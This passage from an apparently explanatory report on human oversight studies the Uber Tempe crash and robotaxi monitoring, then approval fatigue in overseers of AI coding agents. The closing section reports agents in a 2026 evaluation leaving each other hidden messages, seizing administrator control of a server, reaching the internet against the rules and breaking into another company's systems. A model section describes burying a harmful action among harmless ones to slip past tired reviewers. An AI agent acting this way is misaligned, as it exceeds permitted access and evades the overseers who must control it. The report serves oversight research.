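Training looks most useful where people misread the machine or reacted wrongly. It would have done little for the Northwest pilots or the Peach Bottom operators, who already knew they should be watching. Selection looks weak partly because licensing had already removed most unsuitable people, so we can learn little from these cases about how much it would help a company choosing overseers from ordinary applicants.

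All seven cases involved at least two people who could have noticed the problem. If two overseers each miss 20% of problems independently, only 4% of problems will get past both. If the same conversation distracts them both, or they share a mistaken theory, the figure could be close to 20%. A second overseer therefore helps most when they have a separate screen, a different break schedule and no part in the first overseer's decisions. They also need the authority to stop the test themselves, since the third pilot on the Asiana flight spoke up and the landing still continued.

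### Hindsight, missing successes and blame

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the result gave the British about a one-in-three chance of winning, while those who had been told that the British won put the chance at more than half.

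Experts judge each other's work more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. For each case, some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. The share who rated the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent, although the care was the same in both versions.

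The Colgan captain had failed several tests, but he passed every retest, and the NTSB reported that first officers who flew with him the month before the crash thought he flew competently. Nobody knows how many pilots with similar records never had an accident, so it is hard to say whether his failures should have kept him from being hired. The criticism of the FAA over the Washington collision relies less on hindsight, because controllers had raised concerns about the helicopter route before the collision.

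An AI company could reduce hindsight bias in its own investigations by showing reviewers the log only up to the moment before the mistake and mixing it with logs from runs in which nothing went wrong. If most reviewers would also have let the agent continue, replacing the overseer is unlikely to solve the problem.

Accident reports usually lack successful cases for comparison. The Air France investigators partly made up for this by examining more than a dozen other flights on which similar Airbuses had lost their speed readings. Those crews seldom carried out the official procedure, but all of them kept control, so failing to follow it can't explain the crash on its own. It is similarly doubtful that conversation in the cockpit explains the Colgan crash on its own. The NTSB suspected that such talk was common at the airline, and if so, most flights with chatting pilots landed safely.

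Observers can fill some of this gap by watching ordinary work. Homendy cites an FAA study at two air traffic control centres, where about 15% of threats, such as a pilot mishearing an instruction, led to a controller's error, and 13% of errors reduced the margin of safety. Multiplying these rates suggests that only about 2% of threats led to a reduced margin of safety. An AI company could collect similar figures by recording each problem an overseer catches, what they noticed and how long they took.

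The last person to act is the easiest to blame, because their mistake comes closest to the damage and is often recorded. Some investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had named "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the operators could have prevented the accident by leaving the cooling systems on, but said this did not explain why they had turned them down. A new crew with the same training and the same misleading indicator light could easily have made that mistake too.

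Blaming managers can be just as shallow. Almost any organisation has an ignored warning in its files, and hindsight makes that warning look decisive too. A useful investigation identifies something the organisation could have changed beforehand and explains how the change would have helped the person at the controls. Criminal cases tend to have a narrower focus. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

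## Self-driving car tests: safety-driver programmes and the Tempe death

The car in Tempe belonged to Uber, which was testing its own self-driving system on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel. A safety driver, like someone who oversees an AI agent under test, watches an experimental system that its developers expect to make mistakes, whereas the pilots and reactor operators in the earlier cases were watching finished products.

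### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's system in control was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records in detail how the software interpreted her movements.

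| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
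| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the driver got no warning. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

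In signal detection terms, Uber had set a strict criterion for emergency braking and relied on the driver to catch whatever the car missed. The company had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during self-driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on and no response from the driver. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when a British test centre repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo also stopped in time or slowed significantly.

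A camera inside the car showed that the driver was looking down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before impact. The final look began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

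The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure assumes the driver was concentrating on the preceding curve and saw her only on the straight. The estimate may be slightly low, because this car could brake from 44 mph to a stop in about 70 feet, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. In a reconstruction, a police officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and expected the stand-in, so that distance overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have seen her, but the road was lit and nothing blocked the view.

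### What investigators ruled out

The driver had completed Uber's three-week training course, which included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies that acted as jaywalking pedestrians. She had since driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB concluded that her licence, experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash.

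It also found no evidence of fatigue. She was off work from 14 to 16 March and had more than 12 hours available for sleep before her shift on the 17th. She got home from that shift at 3:15 a.m. on the day of the crash and then had about seven hours available for sleep. This does not prove that she was fully rested, because she may not have slept for all of that time. A police specialist saw no sign of drugs or alcohol, but nobody tested her, even though Uber's policy required a test after a crash.

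She had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without a break. She would have been within the limits on working hours for nuclear operators and the 20-minute limit for European airport screeners.

At the start of those 19 minutes, the system had switched itself off with an audible alert, and the safety driver had taken control within three seconds. She could evidently respond quickly to an alert, but the car gave none as Herzberg approached until it was too late.

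The NTSB described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This fits the experiments in which people stopped checking a machine that behaved steadily, and she had spent 73 laps, more than 800 miles, watching one. But she put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so she may have planned to watch a show during it. A break or a more engaging task may help a driver whose attention drifts during a quiet watch, but a driver who plans to watch a show probably needs to know that a supervisor is likely to notice.

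### How Uber supervised its drivers

When this driver joined in June 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn, Uber installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and the company gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars.

The NTSB criticised the decision to remove the second person from the car because that person had also been able to spot hazards, and their presence had reminded the driver to do the job. The remaining driver had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A colleague in the next seat would also almost certainly have noticed the driver watching a television show.

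Supervisors could have seen the same thing on the inward-facing camera, but they rarely reviewed its recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews found that 18 drivers had broken the company's phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, although its policy treated using a phone at the wheel as grounds for dismissal.

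Uber recorded only the reviews that found a violation, so nobody can tell how common the problem was. The 18 violations could have come from 20 reviews or 2,000. The company knew that trained drivers were using their phones but did not start regular checks. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

Regular checks would have taken little time. Uber had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors in Tempe, or about 16 drivers for each supervisor. A supervisor could have watched ten minutes of each driver's footage every week in less than three hours. An AI company could sample its overseers' screen recordings in the same way, as long as it also recorded the checks that found nothing wrong.

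The NTSB traced these failures to a weak safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. The company's only communication about fatigue was a memo reminding supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined. The phone rule was in a general policy booklet, and drivers did not sign it separately.

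Some of these failings matter more than others. A signature would probably not have kept the phone out of the car, but a safety manager independent of operations might have objected when operations removed the second person. An AI company should likewise separate safety from operations, so that the team that wants a test to finish does not also decide how few people can watch it.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency. The other contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests.

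### The criminal case

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The safety driver told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradicted this. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to a show and had been reading work messages on a company phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether that was true. She was looking away from the road in either case, but if the lawyers were right, her employer had helped distract her. An AI company can avoid this by sending an overseer on watch only messages about the run.

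### Uber's rules before and after

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and resumed them in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with new rules.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Longest time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Breaks | 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours; 20 minutes every 2.5 hours recommended | Compulsory after 2 hours |
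| Attention monitoring | Recordings that supervisors seldom watched | Live camera that sounds a chime and sends the supervisor a report |
| Training | At least 3 weeks | At least 3 weeks, with yearly recertification |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during self-driving | On |

The shorter hours are sensible, but they would not have changed the outcome in Tempe, where the driver had been at the wheel for less than an hour. The second person and the live camera address what went wrong there much more directly.

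How much the camera would have helped depends on its settings. Its chime sounds when the driver has looked away for "several seconds", and the driver in Tempe looked down six seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her three seconds to respond, which is within the NTSB's range for an attentive driver, but a chime after five seconds would have left her only one. The camera might have helped more by alerting a supervisor to her 26.5-second look away from the road on the previous lap, provided the supervisor read the report promptly.

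Uber also changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the classification changed and no longer suppressed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to save her without any action by the safety driver. But better software also gives safety drivers less to do, which makes complacency more likely.

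Another new rule allowed any employee to report a concern and request a suspension of testing. This was weaker than stop authority, because someone else could refuse the request.

It is impossible to tell which of these changes worked. Uber made them all at once and then tested on a one-mile loop, where even a poor supervision programme could have gone a long time without a serious crash. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company.

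### The 2019 industry guidance

In November 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published guidance on choosing, training and supervising safety drivers. Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving division contributed to it. AVSC (2019) recommends hiring people who have held a licence for at least three years, have no serious driving offences in that time, and pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal record check.

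The driver in Tempe would probably have met most of these conditions, though an employer might have hesitated over her two speeding tickets from the two years before she joined. AVSC also recommends that employers use interviews and questionnaires to assess whether candidates have a "safety mindset". Candidates should be interested in new technology but "not naively confident of performance and reliability", and should expect the system to fail. This describes the right attitude well, but AVSC offers no evidence that an interview can identify who will keep it after several hundred uneventful trips.

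Training proceeds in stages, and trainees have to pass tests before they can drive on public roads:

- They learn the traffic laws and practise ordinary and evasive driving by hand.
- In the classroom, they study the car's sensors, its controls and its known limitations.
- On a closed course, they watch the system handle scripted situations in which the instructors know what it will do.
- Instructors then introduce faults and situations beyond the system's abilities, so that trainees have to intervene.
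- Finally, trainees work on public roads under supervision, sometimes starting in the passenger seat.

This order makes sense because people who have seen how the car normally behaves are more likely to notice when it behaves oddly. AVSC also wants refresher courses to include fault injection, because drivers seldom use these skills on the road.

AVSC rules out injecting faults on public roads and suggests simulators for the most dangerous ones. But trainees on a closed course know a fault is coming, which is the weakness Casner found in airline drills. AI companies have more freedom to inject faults, because planting a problem in an overseer's log endangers nobody.

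AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving as a starting point. It says companies should adjust this for the difficulty of the route, the maturity of the system and how well rested the driver is, and that drivers should feel free to take extra breaks. Two hours is four times Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention. The two figures may not conflict, because a driver on a busy street has more to look at than Mackworth's volunteers did, but AVSC cites no test of the two-hour interval.

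AVSC says "there is not a definitive body of research around shift limits" for safety drivers. It tells companies to set a written maximum, adapted from the federal rules for jobs such as flying, trucking and running trains. Those rules allow bus drivers 10 hours at the wheel and truck drivers 11. A company could therefore follow the guidance and still set the same 10-hour maximum that Uber had in Tempe. Truck drivers also steer throughout their shift, so they have more to do than someone watching a car steer itself.

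AVSC notes that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as a system improves and failures become rarer, and it asks companies to account for this when they set hours. Its advice on crews partly conflicts with this, because it recommends two people during early testing, when failures are common enough to keep a driver alert. Complacency would be a reason to keep the second person in later testing too.

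Companies should also monitor drivers' attention, either with live warnings or by reviewing recordings periodically. AVSC adds that the monitoring equipment should be mature technology that is not still being tested itself. An AI company that used a new AI model to check whether its overseers were paying attention would go against that advice.

Another recommendation that would transfer easily to AI tests is to brief the crew at least once a day on software changes since their last trip, the system's known limitations and the plan for the day. The preparations should be repeated if the crew, the vehicle or the trip changes. In an AI test, an overseer whose agent received new tools overnight needs to hear about them before the run starts.

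### From guidance to standards and state rules

SAE International, the engineering society whose consortium programme includes AVSC, has its own document on testing self-driving prototypes, J3018. In December 2020 SAE revised it to include AVSC's guidance and upgraded it from an information report to a recommended practice. SAE also advises companies to pair new testers with experienced ones, and to let engineers adjust the software during a road test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. The rule on software adjustments would suit AI tests, in which an engineer may be tempted to change an agent's permissions during a run.

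J3018 is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it. Outside auditors can check whether a company follows it. AVSC reports that in 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD examined the procedures of Argo AI, a self-driving developer, and found that they met or exceeded both documents. Such an audit shows that a company has good procedures, but not that its drivers will always follow them. Uber had a rule against phones, and its safety driver in Tempe broke it.

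AVSC suggested that states use its guidance as a template when they ask companies about driver training. State rules varied widely when the NTSB reviewed them in 2019. California required a permit, trained drivers who were in control or actively monitoring, and prior testing in controlled conditions. Pennsylvania's system was formally voluntary, but all six developers testing there had applied for permits. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked for either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single driver, and all six developers used two people. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced these terms.

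Arizona still had no special requirements for a self-driving test with a person in the car, so another company could have tested there as Uber had. Twenty-one states had no rules on self-driving tests. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to explain, before receiving a permit, how they would manage driver inattention, and asked the association of state vehicle regulators to encourage other states to do the same.

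California also required companies to report each year how often their systems disengaged, counting disengagements by either the driver or the car. The NTSB cites criticism that this could encourage companies to make their cars disengage less readily, which would lower the number but could increase risk. An AI developer that published how often its overseers stopped a run would create a similar incentive to let doubtful runs continue.

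### Crashes with a monitor aboard

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. According to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025), each had a human observer in the front seat. The observer initially sat on the passenger side, and so could order the car to stop but could not reach the pedals or easily steer.

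The news site Electrek later estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, and calculated that this was nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports the estimate, which used about 800,000 miles of paid trips and so implies about 14 crashes. The estimate covers the whole fleet, so it cannot show how much the monitors helped. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's newer Cybercab service, but that service is fully autonomous, so these crashes are not evidence about monitors in the car either.

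Crash totals also include many collisions that no monitor could have prevented. In May 2024 a car going about 86 mph hit a Waymo test vehicle from behind on a Los Angeles freeway. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* notes that the test driver then took control and stopped safely on the shoulder. Similarly, in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber's self-driving cars had before Tempe, another vehicle hit the test car.

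Many of the reported crashes are also minor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, examined 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimates that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing all of a robotaxi's crashes with only police-reported human crashes would therefore make the robotaxi look worse than it is.

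Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Even Waymo's figures are of limited use for judging safety drivers, because they cover miles driven without a safety driver in the car.

A fleet's crash rate depends on both its software and its monitors, so mileage alone would not show how good the monitors are. Suppose one fleet's software makes 100 mistakes that would cause a crash and its monitors prevent 90 of them, while another fleet's software makes 10 such mistakes over the same distance and its monitors prevent none. Both fleets have the same crash rate. To judge the monitors, researchers would need to know how often they stepped in and what would have happened otherwise. Uber asked its drivers to mark on a tablet whether each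 takeover was critical. An AI company could ask its overseers the same question each time they stop a run, then replay the run in a sealed copy of the environment to see what the agent would have done next.

### Injuries to test drivers

Test drivers can also get hurt. In *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, Richman (2026) reports at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 at Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, based on workplace safety data that TechCrunch obtained. The injuries included sprains and whiplash, and most involved sudden braking or swerving. One Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path.

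Estrada (2026) points out in *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* that the number of injuries has risen as companies have expanded their testing. Without knowing how many hours or miles test drivers worked, nobody can say whether the job has become more dangerous or test drivers are simply working more.

Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes because the system had detected something that was not there. Uber had held back its car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms like these. Making a car brake more readily lowers the risk of killing someone outside it but raises the risk of injuring the people inside. A safety driver lets developers choose a setting that balances these risks, provided the driver is watching the road.

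Uber told its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel so they could take over quickly, but this position carries its own risk. In an incident Richman describes, a Waymo suddenly reversed and its spinning steering wheel caught the test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

### Remote assistants

As companies remove safety drivers from their cars, more supervision moves to remote operations centres. A remote assistant typically helps a stuck car, for example by confirming a route around a blocked lane, while the car continues to drive itself. A remote driver steers the car directly. AVSC published a framework for remote assistance in 2023. On 25 August 2026, it added guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants, and on the human factors that affect their performance (AVSC, 2026).

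Remote operators can also contribute to crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes one Tesla crash reported to federal regulators as a remote-operator collision. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the commentator's newsletter Motorhead (2026), counts five interventions by remote operators in the regulators' latest crash data. The newsletter is partisan, and crash reports leave out cases where a remote operator prevented a collision.

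Approving an AI agent's requests is more like remote assistance than like a safety driver's job. A remote assistant may not have been watching before the car's request arrives, and has to understand the situation quickly from what the car sends, without the time Bainbridge's operators had to get a feel for it first.

The arrangement also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In Tempe, Uber's software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote assistant waiting for a request would have been alerted too late. An AI agent that asks for approval only when its software classifies an action as risky has the same weakness, so someone also needs to check the actions it takes without asking.

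## Studies and incidents involving people who oversee AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The company attributes the high rates largely to approval fatigue. To address this, it introduced auto mode, in which a separate AI model called a classifier reviews the riskier actions instead of the user.

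A perfectly attentive user will accept 97 of every 100 commands if 97 are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people stopped reading. The steps users took to avoid permission requests are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

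The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, while they still remember what they wanted. The rejection rate suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't show that they spot danger better in a plan than in a command, because people also reject plans for reasons of taste.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also paid for a controlled trial. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

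Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have refused about 16 if people and software had missed commands independently, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Adding one of these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

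Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The drop could be due to approval fatigue or to differences between the testers. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session.

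The trial did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they had poor sensitivity or a strict criterion for refusing. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of ordinary requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, compared with 3.0 for Anna and Ben at the start of their watch.

These testers are a poor guide to what a trained overseer would do. They had coding work to finish, nobody had told them to look for danger, and a mistake would have harmed nothing they cared about. Anthropic also had a product to promote. The result is best read as a warning against adding oversight to someone's other work without training them for it. *Looks Fine to Me* found that even careful checking can miss problems.

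In Anthropic's own test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The trial included no such careful reviewers, so nobody knows how much better than 13.6% they would have done.

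### How experienced people divide their attention

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Before the agent started, the developers limited what it could do. They then planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Much of their effort went into preventing problems. An overseer who joins a test only when the run begins misses the stages when problems are easiest to prevent.

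Some of the developers also took shortcuts by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, who discuss the same interviews, some also assumed that the agent would follow its plan. That makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because careful approval of a plan protects a test only if somebody then checks that the agent follows it.

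*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, describes experts doing a similar job under time pressure. In four workshops in 2025, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the kinds of answer the system was likely to misjudge, or concentrated on borderline cases. Some chose the answers that were easiest and most enjoyable to mark, which leaves the difficult ones unchecked.

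Both studies show that overseers who can't check everything will choose for themselves what to skip. A test team should decide what to skip in advance and tell the overseers. Because the studies are small and rely on what people said about their work, they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

### A model of limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks how many of an agent's actions should go to a person if each request makes the next review a little worse. In the model, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

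r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 50% after 50 requests and to a floor of 20% after 65.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically. Dangerous actions could get through if the software didn't flag them or if the reviewer was too worn out to catch them.

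| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer is not the safest policy. Suppose a reviewer is already past capacity, ten dangerous actions are still to come, and one more request lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points. On average, the reviewer will then catch 0.2 fewer of the ten. The request is worth making only if it has more than a 20% chance of leading the reviewer to catch a dangerous action itself, and very few routine commands come close to that.

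An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the harmful action had a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions.

The risk scores are the only measurements in this work, which involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that too many requests reduce safety follows from that assumption. The disagreement among reviewers came from three AI personas, which agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Turan acknowledges all this and proposes a human study as the next step.

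In Anthropic's trial, as in Turan's model, detection fell as people reviewed more requests, but Anthropic's testers started at 17%, while Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100%. For people like these testers, cutting the number of requests might at best raise detection from 5% to 17%, so teaching them what a dangerous command looks like would matter more. The model also leaves out time and recovery from rest. Fifty requests tire the reviewer equally whether they arrive in ten minutes or over a whole day, so the model can't help anyone decide how long a break should be.

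A company could measure the curve at modest cost instead of assuming it. It could randomly assign each trained overseer 20, 60 or 120 requests, plant the same problems at different points, and count both the problems caught and the false alarms.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long-term use of AI systems wears away the attention, judgement and expertise that oversight needs. Some of their evidence is about habit, such as the developers' shortcuts and engineers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise a coding agent. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot showed weaker connections between brain regions as they worked. That may only mean the chatbot was doing some of the work, and it is weak evidence of what those people could do without it.

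The best evidence they cite of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using an AI tool that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the tool. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

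A fall of six percentage points in three months is large for doctors who had each done thousands of these examinations, though given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from under 2 points to more than 10. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to use the tool. The clinics did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed between periods.

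If the effect is real, it applies most directly to overseers whose software highlights suspicious actions. They might get worse at noticing the ones it doesn't highlight.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries, which are harder to question. A company can largely prevent this in a high-stakes test by keeping overseers' approvals out of the training data.

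Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections to their position, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. This shows that adapting will be difficult, but not that people will fail to adapt. Claude Code's users did adapt, though many did so by turning off the requests for approval.

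Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but notes that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. A better display also can't help someone who has been approving requests for six hours or who lacks the expertise to judge them. This reply is convincing, and it is why the paper also proposes changes to shifts and roles.

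Mitchell and colleagues also answer the possible objection that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on the ratings of worn-out people won't produce them. A company runs a high-stakes test because it doesn't yet know how the agent will behave, so it can't justify skipping oversight by assuming the agent will behave well.

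Nobody has yet spent months tracking people who oversee agents to measure whether they catch fewer problems over time. A company that plants problems and records how many its overseers catch could find out within a year.

### Who was watching in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during the ExploitGym evaluation. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had noticed related behaviour several times before. The agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had been leaving messages for one another on a shared server.

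| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report does not say |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the shared server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
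| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert showed unusual account activity | Staff connected it to the break-in and stopped ExploitGym |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In the chain set out at the beginning, the attention step worked on 27 June, at least with the help of a tool. Responders saw the message board and knew which test it came from. Recognition or action failed, because they judged that the run could continue. The break-in happened two weeks after that decision.

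According to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it nine days earlier. Similarly, the warning from Davis-Besse had not reached the crew at Three Mile Island. An overseer who lets a run continue after an alert should leave a written note that the next person has to read.

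The events of 27 June may have seemed less serious at the time than they do in hindsight. ExploitGym agents are assigned to attack software, so a security alert about them was not surprising. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the on-call staff were careless or made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong.

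People stopped the test on 20 July, but OpenAI does not say who had the authority to stop it on 27 June, or whether the on-call staff made the decision or only gave advice. The company now promises to define who may pause a run and who may approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but they then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

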